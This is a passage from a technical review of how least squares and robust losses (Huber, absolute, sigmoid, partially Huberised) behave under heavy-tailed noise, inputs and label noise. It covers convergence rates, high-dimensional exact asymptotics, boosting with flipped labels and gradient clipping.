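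The minimum length is essential. If the class contained much shorter intervals, least squares could fit one around the outlier with almost no effect elsewhere, and the distance from zero would be closer to 0.01.

Least absolute deviations would avoid this mistake. With standard normal noise, moving the prediction to 1 reduces the absolute error on the outlier by only 1 and increases the total on the other 99 points by about 37. Han and Wellner show that least absolute deviations keeps the rate N^(−1/(2+α)) under the same conditions on the class, if the noise has a finite first moment, median zero and a smooth enough density. The slower rate is therefore due to least squares, not to the difficulty of the problem. The same danger arises in fitting step functions with unknown jumps, or the edge of a shape in an image, because those classes also contain tall, narrow functions.

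Their formal lower bound holds only up to logarithmic factors, for classes that change with N and for values of p that grow slowly with N, so it does not cover a fixed p = 2. Extra structure can reduce the number of moments needed. For example, increasing functions have α = 1, yet two moments are enough to fit them at the rate N^(−1/3).

*New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to classes with α of 2 or more and to losses other than the squared loss.

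### Noise that depends on the inputs

The layer argument fails if large noise tends to occur at particular inputs, because the points in the high layers are then not an ordinary sample. Han and Wellner's counterexample is the earlier regression through the origin in which the noise is X or −X at random. If X has tail index a between 2 and 4, the error in the slope shrinks like N^(−(1−2/a)). For a = 2.2 this is N^(−1/11), so halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many observations. As a approaches 2, the exponent approaches 0.

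Lighter-tailed noise helps, but no finite number of noise moments restores the usual rate on its own. Suppose the noise is ±|X|^(2/p), where X has only slightly more than two moments. The noise then has p moments, but its product with X has only about 2p/(p + 2) moments. The slope error therefore shrinks roughly like N^(−(1/2−1/p)), which is N^(−1/4) for p = 4 and N^(−0.45) for p = 20. The inputs also need lighter tails. When the inputs and the noise both have fourth moments, Lecué and Mendelson's theorem for dependent noise recovers the rate d/N.

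*On Least Squares Estimation Under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors* (Kuchibhotla and Patra, 2019) allows the noise to depend on the input in richer function classes by limiting that dependence in another way. The noise must have mean zero at every input, its variance given the input must stay below a fixed bound, and the functions must be bounded. Han and Wellner's counterexample violates both bounds, and its noise, ±X, has variance X² given X.

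Their theorem also uses a bound on how much a function near f* can differ from it at any one input. If that difference is at most a constant times r^s for functions at distance r from f*, then 2/s noise moments are enough for the rate N^(−1/(2+α)). For linear functions of a fixed number of bounded inputs, s = 1 and two moments suffice. A function with limited slope can differ from f* by h only if it also differs over a stretch of width proportional to h. Its squared distance from f* is then of order h³, so h is of order r^(2/3), which gives s = 2/3, and the theorem requires three moments. Interval indicators have height 1 however short the interval is, so s = 0.

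| Class | α | Rate under normal noise | Moments, independent noise (Han and Wellner) | Moments, dependent noise (Kuchibhotla and Patra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, bounded slope | 1 | N^(−1/3) | 3 | 3 |
| One input, two bounded derivatives | 1/2 | N^(−2/5) | 5 | 2.5 |
| One input, convex | 1/2 | N^(−2/5), up to logarithms | 5 | 3 |
| Three inputs, two bounded derivatives | 3/2 | N^(−2/7) | 2.3 | 3.5 |
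| One input, bounded slope, plus interval indicators | 1 | N^(−1/3) | 3 | no finite number |

These numbers of moments are sufficient, but some are certainly higher than necessary. If one measures entropy by the largest difference between two functions instead of the root mean square difference, Kuchibhotla and Patra's requirement falls from 3 to about 2.3 in the first row and from 3.5 to about 2.2 in the fourth. A calculation for a single outlier suggests that the requirement for bounded slopes is also too high. An outlier of size N^(1/2) can pull a function with bounded slope only about N^(−3/8) away from f*, which is less than the N^(−1/3) error that ordinary noise causes.

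For s = 0 and α = 1, their guarantee with three moments is a rate of N^(−1/4), slower than Han and Wellner's N^(−1/3) for independent noise. They leave open whether least squares can be that slow or whether the bound is loose.

They also prove that the error exceeds D times its typical size with probability at most a constant times D^(−p), at least for s below 1. Their bound at failure probability δ therefore grows like δ^(−1/p). With three moments, lowering δ from 0.1 to 0.0001 multiplies the bound by 10. They call this dependence optimal and cite Lecué and Mendelson's lower bound, but that result concerns noise with two moments and linear functions of normal inputs.

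*Estimating a regression function under possible heteroscedastic and heavy-tailed errors* (2025) replaces least squares with another estimator. The new estimator's risk bound contains the term σ_p (D/N)^(1−1/p), where D now measures the complexity of the model and σ_p is the p-th root of the average p-th moment of the errors. The bound holds with the most favourable p, so the user need not know how heavy the tails are.

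### Samples that depend on their own past

In a time series, each observation depends on earlier ones. *On Empirical Risk Minimization with Dependent and Heavy-Tailed Data* assumes this dependence fades exponentially with the time between observations. The proof cuts the series into blocks and treats blocks that are far enough apart as nearly independent, so the number of blocks replaces N as the effective sample size.

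Under the small-ball condition, the general bound on the distance from f* is close to N^(−1/4) when the products of noise and functions have tails that fall like exp(−t^η) for some η > 0. If the products only have a polynomial tail with index η above 2, the bound is close to N^(−(1−1/η)/4), or N^(−1/6) for η = 3, and the failure probability is polynomially small in N rather than exponentially small in a power of N. Both rates are slower than the N^(−1/2) of ordinary linear regression, at least partly because the assumptions are weak. When the tails fall like exp(−t^η), the bound improves to nearly N^(−1/2), apart from the complexity of the class, if the eighth moment of every difference f − h is comparable to its variance. A fourth moment is enough when the noise is independent of the inputs.

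In one of the paper's examples, the inputs are normal and follow an autoregression, and the independent noise has a polynomial tail. Least squares then has only the polynomial guarantee, while the Huber loss restores an exponentially small failure probability. This agrees with Mendelson's result for independent samples.

Han and Wellner's theorem allows a different kind of dependence, in which the noise values may depend on one another in any way, as long as they are independent of the inputs and every function in the class has mean zero. The mean-zero condition excludes an intercept. This exclusion is necessary because if all the noise values were equal to the same random number, an intercept would absorb that number however large the sample was.

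### Kernel ridge regression

The strongest recent argument for least squares under heavy-tailed noise concerns a penalised version. Kernel ridge regression uses a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs, and fits a weighted sum of the similarities to the sample points. It minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ here denotes the norm that belongs to the kernel, which is typically large for rough functions, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. For two decades, proofs of its optimal rates had assumed noise with exponentially decaying tails. Mollenhauer, Mücke and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized least squares learning with heavy-tailed noise is minimax optimal*, replaced this with a finite moment of some order p ≥ 3. The noise may depend on the inputs, but its mean given the input must be zero, and its variance and p-th moment given the input must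 stay below fixed bounds σ² and Q. Student noise with 4 degrees of freedom qualifies, and with 3 it just misses.

The method is a form of linear regression, because the kernel turns each input into a vector φ(X), possibly with infinitely many coordinates, and f is a linear function of that vector. Mollenhauer and colleagues assume that k(x, x) is bounded, which limits the length of φ(X) and rules out extreme leverage points. The noise affects the fit only through the average of the vectors ξᵢφ(Xᵢ). The largest noise value contributes about N^(1/p)/N to this average, which is less than the ordinary fluctuation of order N^(−1/2) whenever p > 2. In the interval example, by contrast, the fit could respond to one point at full height.

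Using a version of the Fuk–Nagaev inequality for vectors, they bound the effect of the noise by a factor that depends on λ times the larger of

(Q/(δN^(p−1)))^(1/p) and σ √(ln(6c/δ)/N),

where c depends only on p. The second, normal-like part dominates as long as

δ · (ln(6c/δ))^(p/2) ≥ (Q/σ^p) · N^(−(p−2)/2).

Leaving out the logarithm and the constants, δ must be at least N^(−(p−2)/2), the same threshold as for a sample mean.

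| Finite noise moments p | Smallest δ in the normal-like range, N = 1,000 | Smallest δ in the normal-like range, N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |

A second theorem gives the optimal rates. It uses two more numbers, the smoothness ν of the true function (at least 1/2, with no further gain above 1) and an exponent b between 0 and 1. The exponent describes how quickly the eigenvalues of the kernel decay, and a smaller b means a simpler problem. For a fixed δ and a large enough N, the distance from the true function is at most a constant times

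(ln(8c/δ)/N)^(ν/(2ν+b)),

for ν up to 1. With ν = 1 and b = 1/2, the error shrinks like N^(−2/5). These are the same rates as under light-tailed noise, and the formula for λ is the same too. A user who sets λ by this formula does not have to know p.

The sharper theorem has a narrower normal-like range. If the eigenvalue bound is tight, Nλ^(1−b) replaces N in the condition on δ. In the example with ν = 1 and b = 1/2, Nλ^(1−b) is about N^(4/5), so for p = 4 and a million observations the smallest δ in the range rises from 10⁻⁶ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

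### Fragile or robust

In November 2026 Tajdini and colleagues still wrote that least squares "can be highly suboptimal under heavy tails", whereas Mollenhauer and colleagues put "minimax optimal" in their title. The two claims are compatible because the analyses behind them fix different quantities first. Mollenhauer and colleagues fix δ and a bound on a higher moment of the noise, then let N grow. Lecué and Mendelson fix N and δ, then look for the worst noise with variance 1.

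The worst noise has a third moment of √(N/δ), which exceeds any fixed bound once N is large enough. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the third moment is 1,000. With Q = 1,000, σ = 1 and c = 1, the condition for the normal-like range holds only from about 1.5 billion observations. The robust reading is also true for this noise, but it would be of little use to someone with 1,000 observations.

"Optimal" also refers only to how the error shrinks with N, up to a constant factor. As the Student example showed, least squares can have the same rate as the Huber loss and still need many more observations to reach the same precision.

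The small-δ behaviour matters more the more fits someone makes. In a single regression with a tolerated failure probability of 5%, Student noise would make little difference. Among a million independent regressions like those in the first table, the worst squared error would be around 0.05 with normal noise and around 6 with Student noise.

Least squares is not robust even for a single fit when extreme noise tends to coincide with extreme inputs, or when the class contains functions tall and narrow enough to follow an outlier. In those cases, its typical error shrinks more slowly. Kuchibhotla and Patra, whose theorems mostly favour least squares, say they are "not arguing for the universal use" of it. But Tajdini and colleagues note that computationally feasible median-of-means alternatives typically need stronger assumptions, or have a slower rate or a worse dependence on δ.

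## Exact errors when dimension grows with the sample, 2013–2026

The theorems so far bound the error of ERM only up to constants, and some of those constants are so large that the theorems do not cover datasets with only a few observations per input. To find the error in such problems, statisticians and physicists let N and d grow together while the ratio N/d stays fixed, a setting known as proportional asymptotics.

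With N/d fixed, the error does not shrink to zero, because every new input brings another coefficient to estimate. But for a given noise distribution, it settles at a definite number. For least squares with normal inputs, the mean squared error of σ²d/(N − d − 1) given earlier tends to

σ²/(N/d − 1).

At N/d = 2 the squared error equals the noise variance. Random fluctuations around the limit vanish as d grows, because the squared error is a sum over many coefficients. Such results can rank two losses with the same rate, but they require a specific model of the data and describe the typical sample rather than the rare bad one.

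### Least squares against absolute loss

In classical theory, where the dimension d stays fixed while the sample size N grows, the best loss is the negative log-likelihood of the noise. For double-exponential noise, with density proportional to exp(−|t|), this is the absolute loss, and minimising it gives half the squared error of least squares in that limit.

In 2013 Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean, Peter Bickel, Chinghway Lim and Bin Yu published a result that contradicts this ranking when d is large. Yu (2013), in *Stability*, reports that least squares beats the absolute loss for double-exponential noise once d/N exceeds about 0.3. The team had first noticed the effect in simulations. In his slides *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*, Bickel (2012) compares the predicted ratio of the two errors with averages over 1,000 simulated samples of 1,000 observations each, and the predictions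 closely match the simulations.

The explanation starts with a point that the fit has not seen. Remove one observation, fit the others, and predict the removed one. The prediction error is the noise ξ plus the combined effect of d small coefficient errors. With normal inputs of variance 1, that second part is a normal variable whose standard deviation r is the distance between the fitted and true coefficients. The held-out error is therefore

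e = ξ + rZ,

with Z standard normal and independent of ξ. If N/d is large, r is small and e looks like the noise. At N/d = 2, half the variance of e under least squares comes from the normal part, so a loss designed for the noise alone no longer suits the errors that the fit has to deal with.

Putting the point back pulls the fit towards it, and its error shrinks from e to a residual y that solves y + cℓ′(y) = e. The constant c and the distance r follow from two equations:

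E[dy/de] = 1 − d/N and E(e − y)² = (d/N) r².

For the squared loss, y is a fixed multiple of e, and the first equation sets that multiple to 1 − d/N. The second equation then becomes (d/N)²(σ² + r²) = (d/N)r², which gives r² = σ²/(N/d − 1), as before.

Under the absolute loss, the error shrinks towards zero by c, or becomes zero if it is at most c in absolute value. By the first equation, a share d/N of the points have a residual of exactly zero, so at N/d = 2 the absolute loss fits half the sample perfectly, including the noise.

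### A best loss for each ratio

Bean and his co-authors next looked for the convex loss with the smallest r at a given N/d. According to Bean (2013), in *High-dimensional regression*, the smallest possible r solves

r² I(r) = d/N,

where I(r) is the Fisher information of ξ + rZ, meaning the expected squared slope of the logarithm of its density. The classical formula has I(0), the information in the noise alone, in the same place. For double-exponential noise of variance 1, I(0) is 2, but at N/d = 2 the added normal error lowers the information to about 0.55.

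With the best loss, the residual on each point after the refit equals the expected value of its noise given its held-out error e. For normal noise this expectation is proportional to e, so least squares is the best convex loss at every ratio N/d. For double-exponential noise, the best loss is curved near zero and nearly linear far from it, much like a smoothed Huber loss. As N/d grows, the curved part shrinks and the loss approaches the absolute loss.

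Solving these equations for double-exponential noise of variance 1 gives the following squared distances r².

| N/d | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Best convex loss for that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.0059 | 0.0056 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.086 | 0.076 |
| 3.3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 0.91 |

Even with 100 observations per input, the absolute loss has an error about 18% above the classical prediction of 0.005.

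The first derivation was heuristic. El Karoui (2013), in *Asymptotic behavior of unregularized and ridge-regularized high-dimensional robust regression estimators*, proved the equations for fits with a ridge penalty, a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, and recovered the unpenalised case under extra conditions on the loss. Donoho and Montanari had announced a proof for normal inputs two weeks earlier. El Karoui's proof also covers non-normal inputs if their coordinates are independent and have light tails. Yu adds that the changeover came at about the same ratio in simulations with inputs from a brain-imaging experiment, but that the effect depends on random inputs and does not carry over to fixed orthogonal designs.

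These results do not justify using least squares under heavy-tailed noise. Double-exponential noise has finite moments of every order, and El Karoui's theorem assumes this of any noise it covers. The formula for the best loss requires a noise density with a concave logarithm, which excludes every polynomial tail. If the noise has infinite variance, the mean squared error of least squares is infinite at any ratio of dimension to sample size.

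### Inputs that share one random scale

*High-dimensional robust regression under heavy-tailed data* (Adomaityte, Defilippis and colleagues, 2023) extended the exact calculations to heavy tails in both the noise and the inputs. Each input vector in the model is a normal vector multiplied by a single positive random number. If that number has a heavy tail, so does every coordinate, and a point's coordinates are large together, roughly as stock returns are on a turbulent day.

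They first kept the inputs normal and made only the noise heavy-tailed. A Huber loss with the best threshold γ but only a very weak ridge penalty did worse than the Bayes-optimal estimator, which knows the distributions of the noise and the coefficients. Tuning the penalty as well brought the Huber fit to the Bayes-optimal error or very near it. With few observations per input, then, the Huber loss's bounded slope is not enough, because much of the error comes from having too many coefficients to estimate. The comparison favours the ridge penalty, however, because the true coefficients came from a normal distribution, which is the case this penalty suits.

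For a weak penalty of strength λ, the error as a function of γ has two minima, one at an ordinary threshold and one at a threshold about as small as λ. As N/d increases, the lower minimum switches abruptly from the tiny threshold to the ordinary one. The tiny threshold effectively strengthens the penalty. When γ is close to zero, the Huber loss is nearly γ|t|, so dividing the objective by γ leaves the absolute loss with a penalty of strength λ/γ, which is no longer weak when γ is about as small as λ.

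Mixing in noise with tail index 2.2 lowered the error when Adomaityte and colleagues held the variance at 1. More of the variance then came from rare points, whose influence the Huber loss limits, and the ordinary points became less noisy. Infinite-variance noise raised the error, but the squared error of the tuned Huber fit still fell in proportion to d/N when N/d was large. The slower rates of Sun and colleagues apply to the worst noise distribution with a given moment, whereas Adomaityte and colleagues studied symmetric noise with a fixed distribution.

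Heavy-tailed inputs had a more surprising effect. Suppose the noise has finite variance and the inputs have tail index a. For large N/d, the typical distance between fitted and true coefficients shrinks like

- (N/d)^(−1/2) if a is above 2,
- (N/d)^(−1/a) if a is below 2,

with an extra logarithmic gain at a = 2. So once the inputs have infinite variance, a heavier tail means a faster rate, for both the squared and the Huber loss. Most of the theorems in earlier sections cannot express this, because they measure the distance between two functions by a root mean square that is infinite here.

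A test with real inputs used the daily returns of 858 New York stocks over 2,519 days. The lengths of the return vectors had a tail index of about 3.3. The theory for heavy-tailed inputs predicted the error of ridge regression much better than the one for normal inputs. The outputs were simulated from a linear model with normal noise, so the test checked only the model of the inputs.

### Independent heavy-tailed coordinates

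A shared scale is a convenient assumption because the input is a normal vector once the scale is known, but it does not describe a sensor array in which interference hits one channel at a time. In October 2026, Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima solved the model in which the coordinates are independent and each is heavy-tailed, in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data*.

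Their coordinates follow a symmetric stable distribution with tail index a between 0 and 2. "Stable" means that a sum of independent copies has the same distribution as one copy, apart from its scale. The case a = 1 is the Cauchy distribution. The outputs are

Y = d^(−1/a) ⟨b*, X⟩ + noise,

where the factor d^(−1/a) keeps the first term at a constant size as d grows. The noise is independent of the inputs, and both the noise and the true coefficients are sub-Gaussian. The fit minimises a convex loss, either the squared loss or one with bounded slope, plus a strongly convex penalty such as ridge.

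On a new input, the prediction differs from the noiseless output by d^(−1/a) Σⱼ Xⱼ(b̂ⱼ − b*ⱼ). Because the coordinates are stable, this sum is again a stable variable S multiplied by q^(1/a), where

q = (1/d) Σⱼ |b̂ⱼ − b*ⱼ|^a.

Thus q alone determines the distribution of the prediction error. Takanami and colleagues find that q shrinks like a constant times d/N when N/d is large. The median error is proportional to q^(1/a), so it falls like (N/d)^(−1/a). The probability of an error above a fixed level t is about a constant times q/t^a, so it falls only like (N/d)^(−1). With normal inputs, the median falls like (N/d)^(−1/2), but the probability of an error above a fixed level falls exponentially in N/d.

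For a = 1, ten times as much data makes the median error ten times smaller, compared with about three times smaller for normal inputs. The extra data makes a large error only ten times rarer. The next table adds the constants for ridge regression with the Bayes-optimal penalty, normally distributed coefficients and normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. In this setting q ≈ 0.40 d/N, and the normal inputs have variance 1.

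| N/d | Median error, Cauchy inputs | Chance of an error above 1, Cauchy inputs | Median error, normal inputs | Chance of an error above 1, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.034 | about 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| 1,000 | 0.00040 | 0.00025 | 0.011 | about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰ |

The mean squared prediction error is infinite for every a below 2, however much data there is, because S has infinite variance. For a = 1, even the mean absolute error is infinite. The average squared error of these fits on new data would show no stable improvement, although the typical prediction becomes accurate very quickly.

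### Extreme inputs in training and in use

The fast rate comes from leverage points. The largest of a coordinate's N draws has a size of order N^(1/a), so after scaling by d^(−1/a), it multiplies that coordinate's coefficient by a factor of order (N/d)^(1/a) in the output. If the rest of the output is uncertain by order one, dividing by this factor determines the coefficient to within about (N/d)^(−1/a). The point (1,000, 1,000) in the earlier regression through the origin helped the fit in the same way.

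This works only because the noise does not grow with the input. If the noise were X or −X at random, as in Han and Wellner's counterexample, dividing it by the input would leave an error of order one however extreme the input was. Takanami and colleagues do not treat heavy-tailed noise, so their rates do not cover samples where the inputs and the noise both have extreme values.

A new input can be extreme in coordinates where the training data were less informative. If its j-th coordinate is huge, even a small error in b̂ⱼ causes a large prediction error. More training data reduces the coefficient errors but doesn't make extreme new inputs rarer. By the single-large-term principle, a prediction error above t most likely comes from one coordinate. Coordinate j causes such an error with probability proportional to |b̂ⱼ − b*ⱼ|^a/(d t^a), and summing over the coordinates gives a multiple of q/t^a.

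When the inputs are independent and heavy-tailed, the same fit also estimates some coefficients better than others. A few large entries dominate the column of inputs for each coefficient, and only some columns contain a very informative extreme value. With normal inputs, each observation has a tiny influence on each coefficient and these influences average out, so the balance between noise and information is the same for every coefficient. The exact solution therefore requires a whole distribution of random functions in the heavy-tailed case, but only a few numbers in the normal case.

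### Why independent extremes help more than shared ones

Takanami and colleagues gave the input vectors the same distribution of lengths in both models so that they could compare the two kinds of heavy-tailed input fairly. For Bayes-optimal ridge regression with normal noise and normally distributed coefficients, the error q is strictly smaller with independent coordinates than in the other model at every N/d.

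They attribute the difference to where the large values fall. Independent extremes occur at different coordinates in different observations, which spreads the information over many coefficients, whereas a shared scale concentrates it in fewer directions. The two cases also differ in how much a single extreme observation reduces the error. Suppose there are 100 coefficients, each with prior variance 1, and a = 1, so that q is the mean absolute error. An extreme observation dominated by one coordinate reveals that coefficient almost exactly and lowers q by 1%. An equally long observation with a shared scale reveals one weighted sum of all 100 coefficients, which lowers each variance by about 1% on average and q by only about 0.5%.

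As N/d grows, the sample covers enough directions in either model, and the two errors agree to leading order, including the constant. Independent coordinates therefore help mainly when N/d is small. The comparison has been worked out only for this Bayes-optimal fit, not for the Huber loss.

### The replica method and the simulations

Both heavy-tailed analyses rely on the replica method from statistical physics. It assigns each coefficient vector b a weight exp(−β × training objective), so that for large β nearly all the weight lies near the minimiser. The total weight W depends on the sample, and the calculation needs the average of ln W, which is hard to obtain directly. The average of Wⁿ is easier for whole numbers n, because it describes n copies of the fit that share one sample. The method extends the resulting formula to n near zero and uses

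E ln W = lim_{n→0} (ln E Wⁿ)/n.

The extension from whole numbers to zero is not rigorous. Takanami and colleagues also assume that the copies are interchangeable, a condition called replica symmetry. They know of no convex problem in the proportional setting where this assumption has given a wrong answer. Rigorous proofs confirm the corresponding formulas for normally distributed inputs.

For heavy-tailed inputs, the support for the theory comes from simulations, and the theory matched their results closely. The simulations used the Huber loss with γ = 1, standard normal coefficients and normal noise of standard deviation 0.5. They set d = 128 to test the two scaling laws, d = 256 to measure q, and d = 4,096 to compare the full distribution of coefficient errors. Each result is an average over eight independent trials.

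Further runs at d = 256 replaced the stable inputs with Pareto and Student inputs with the same tail, and the errors fell on the same curve, as the theory predicts. For symmetric inputs with infinite variance, the limiting error depends on the input distribution only through the tail index a and the constant C in P(|X| > x) ≈ Cx^(−a). The shape of the middle of the distribution, where nearly all the draws fall, has no effect on the limit. For sub-Gaussian inputs, the limiting error depends on the input distribution only through its mean and variance.

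## Classification losses and neural network training, 2008–2026

In regression, a point can lie far from the fit because Y is unbounded, whereas in classification Y is a label, coded here as 1 or −1, and neither label is more extreme than the other. A point can still dominate the fit if the model assigns it the wrong label with high confidence. Its influence then depends on the slope of the loss, as in regression.

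### Losses on confident mistakes

A classifier computes a score f(X) and predicts the label Y from the score's sign. The margin m = Y f(X) is positive when the prediction is right, and its size measures the model's confidence. The exponential loss is e^(−m), and the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^m), never exceeds 1. All three losses fall as the margin grows, so their slopes are negative, and the table gives their absolute values.

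| Loss | Loss at margin −10 | Slope at −1 | Slope at −5 | Slope at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 22,026 | 2.7 | 148 | 22,026 |
| Logistic | 10.0 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

Under the exponential loss, the gradient with respect to the margin is about 8,100 times as large for a point at margin −10 as for a point at margin −1. The logistic loss behaves like the Huber loss, with a gradient that levels off as the margin becomes more negative. The sigmoid loss is redescending, so badly misclassified points have almost no influence on the fit. Like other redescending losses, it is not convex.

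Heavy tails can enter through the scores. If the scores have tail index a and a fixed share of even the most confident predictions are wrong, the logistic loss also has tail index a, while the exponential loss has an infinite expectation. Even if the scores are normal, the exponential loss has a log-normal tail.

### Boosting with flipped labels

Boosting builds a classifier as a weighted vote of many simple ones. AdaBoost, the best-known version, chooses the weights by reducing the exponential loss one weight at a time. Experiments in the late 1990s showed that AdaBoost can do badly on noisy data, and most people blamed the exponential loss. LogitBoost and MadaBoost replaced that loss with ones that grow only linearly on mistakes.

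Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that this change is not enough. Their theorem covers every convex loss that has a continuous slope, never increases with the margin, has a negative slope at zero and tends to zero for large margins. For any such loss and any label-flipping probability between 0 and 1/2, they construct a data set that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but after random flips, the linear classifier with the smallest expected loss misclassifies half of the original examples.

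The construction needs only four examples, all with label 1. For the logistic loss, they can be (1, 0), (0.02, 0.1) and two copies of (0.02, −0.02). The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four correctly. If each label flips with probability 0.1, the score ax₁ + bx₂ that minimises the expected logistic loss has a ≈ 2.45 and b ≈ 9.27. It gives the two identical examples a score of −0.14 and so misclassifies both.

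A correct classifier with a = 50 and b = 0 gives the three small examples a score of 1. It also gives the first example a score of 50, so that example has a loss of 50 whenever its label is flipped, which adds 5 to the expected total loss. The fitted value of a is therefore small, and the scores of the small examples depend more on b, which helps (0.02, 0.1) at the expense of the other two small examples. The expected total loss is about 2.2 at the fitted weights and 6.2 at the correct ones.

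This result concerns wrong labels and involves no heavy tails, since the inputs all lie in the unit disc and a flipped label is a corrupted record rather than a genuine draw. The mechanism is still the same as in regression. The slope of a convex loss cannot shrink towards zero as a mistake gets worse, and (1, 0) acts as a leverage point because it is about 35 times as long as (0.02, −0.02).

Long and Servedio also tested yes-or-no base classifiers on 100 artificial data sets, each with 4,000 examples, 21 features and 10% of the labels flipped. A majority vote of all 21 features misclassifies only the examples with flipped labels. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, so losses that grow more slowly helped only a little. In the theory, stopping early does not help either, and the error can still be arbitrarily close to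 one half under a limit on the total weight fixed in advance.

### Replies to the boosting result

Later authors often took the theorem to show a flaw in convex losses in general. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects such statements, including one that calls methods based on convex losses "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) had noted more cautiously that the failure could come from the loss, the algorithm or a combination of the two.

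One response was to use non-convex losses. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost, which uses such a loss, copes with flipped labels. The sigmoid loss shows why this can work. Its values at margins m and −m add up to 1, so flipping 10% of the labels at random changes an expected loss of L to 0.1 + 0.8L. The ranking of functions by expected loss therefore stays the same, including which one is best.

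A convex loss can have this property only if it is a straight line. If φ(m) + φ(−m) is constant, then φ(m) equals a constant minus φ(−m), so a convex φ is also concave. In 2015 van Rooyen and co-authors proposed the linear "unhinged" loss, 1 − m, to which the theorem does not apply because the loss can be negative. They proved that, for linear classifiers with weight vectors of limited length, random label flips do not change the accuracy of the classifier that minimises this loss.

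Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied that the unhinged loss can give poor accuracy even without label noise. The loss falls as much when the margin grows on a correctly classified example as on a misclassified one, and its best weight vector points in the direction of the average of YX. Suppose all labels are 1, with a quarter of the examples at (1, 0), a quarter at about (0.05, 0.999) and half at (0.05, −0.1). The average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last half a negative score, even though every label is correct and a linear classifier could classify every example correctly. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

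Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, blame the linear class rather than the loss or the algorithm. The four examples partly support this view. If the class could score each distinct input separately, minimising the logistic loss would give every input a score of ln 9 ≈ 2.2, where the predicted probability of label 1 is 0.9, and all four predictions would be right. But the sigmoid loss also gets all four right with linear scores, so the failure in this example requires both a convex loss and a restricted class.

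### Gradient clipping as a change of loss

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their average loss, and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit τ. Engineers adopted it to keep training stable, but it can also change which function fits best.

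For a linear model with loss r²/2, where r is the residual, the gradient on one example is rX. Capping r at ±γ gives the gradient of the Huber loss, so training with capped residuals is Huber regression.

Clipping the length of the whole gradient, rX, also limits the influence of extreme inputs. This length is |r| times ‖X‖, so the cap applies once |r| exceeds τ/‖X‖. The result is a Huber loss with a lower threshold for more extreme inputs. In the earlier regression with a leverage point at (1,000, 0), clipping each example's gradient at τ = 1 limits that point's gradient to length 1 and restores a slope of 0.99, as Hampel's weights did.

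All this assumes that the algorithm clips each example's gradient separately, whereas standard practice is to clip the average gradient over a batch. We can see the difference by fitting a constant c to the nine observations at 0 and one at 100, with loss r²/2. The gradient on a batch is c minus the batch mean, and clipping it at 1 gives the gradient of a Huber loss applied to batch means. The table shows the value of c at which the average clipped gradient is zero when each batch is a random subset of the ten observations.

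| Batch size | Share of batches with the outlier | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 60% | 16 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 |

Gradient clipping gives the Huber fit when each batch holds one example. With a single batch of the whole sample, clipping only slows the approach to the mean. With batches of six, most batches contain the outlier and have a mean of 16.7, so the fit ends up above the overall mean. Clipping batch averages therefore resembles the median of means, which also works only while most blocks are free of outliers.

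### Clipping and label noise

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) showed in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* that, for a linear model and batches of one example, gradient clipping is equivalent to replacing the loss with a straight line wherever its slope exceeds the clipping threshold. The new loss is still convex, so Long and Servedio's construction applies. For any threshold, there is a separable distribution on which the linear classifier that minimises this loss does no better than guessing once some labels are flipped. For the logistic loss, capping the slope at 1 changes nothing, because the slope never reaches 1.

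Their remedy clips a different part of the gradient. The logistic loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the observed label. Menon and colleagues replace −ln p with a straight line in p wherever p is below 1/τ, for some τ > 1:

−τp + ln τ + 1.

This "partially Huberised" loss never exceeds 1 + ln τ. With τ = 2, it equals the logistic loss for positive margins and twice the sigmoid loss plus a constant for negative ones. Its gradient with respect to the margin therefore approaches zero as a mistake becomes more confident.

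They prove that the best function for clean labels has an excess risk of at most some constant under flipped labels. Such a constant exists for any bounded loss, so the guarantee means little unless the constant is small. The experiments are stronger evidence. On samples of 1,000 points from a distribution like Long and Servedio's, with 45% of labels flipped, classifiers trained with the modified loss often separated clean test data almost perfectly, while those trained with the logistic loss or its clipped version did much worse.

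They also trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs. Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to more than two classes. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Training loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 92.4 | 72.4 | 61.4 | 40.6 |
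| Cross-entropy, clipped gradients | 88.3 | 68.7 | 56.7 | 44.2 |
| Linear, 1 − p | 91.3 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 69.3 |
| Partially Huberised, τ = 2 | 91.6 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 72.2 |

Clipping helped only at the highest noise level. But the experiment clipped batch gradients, so it does not directly test the loss in the theorem. Menon and colleagues also say that a nonlinear network is unlikely to fail as badly as their worst case.

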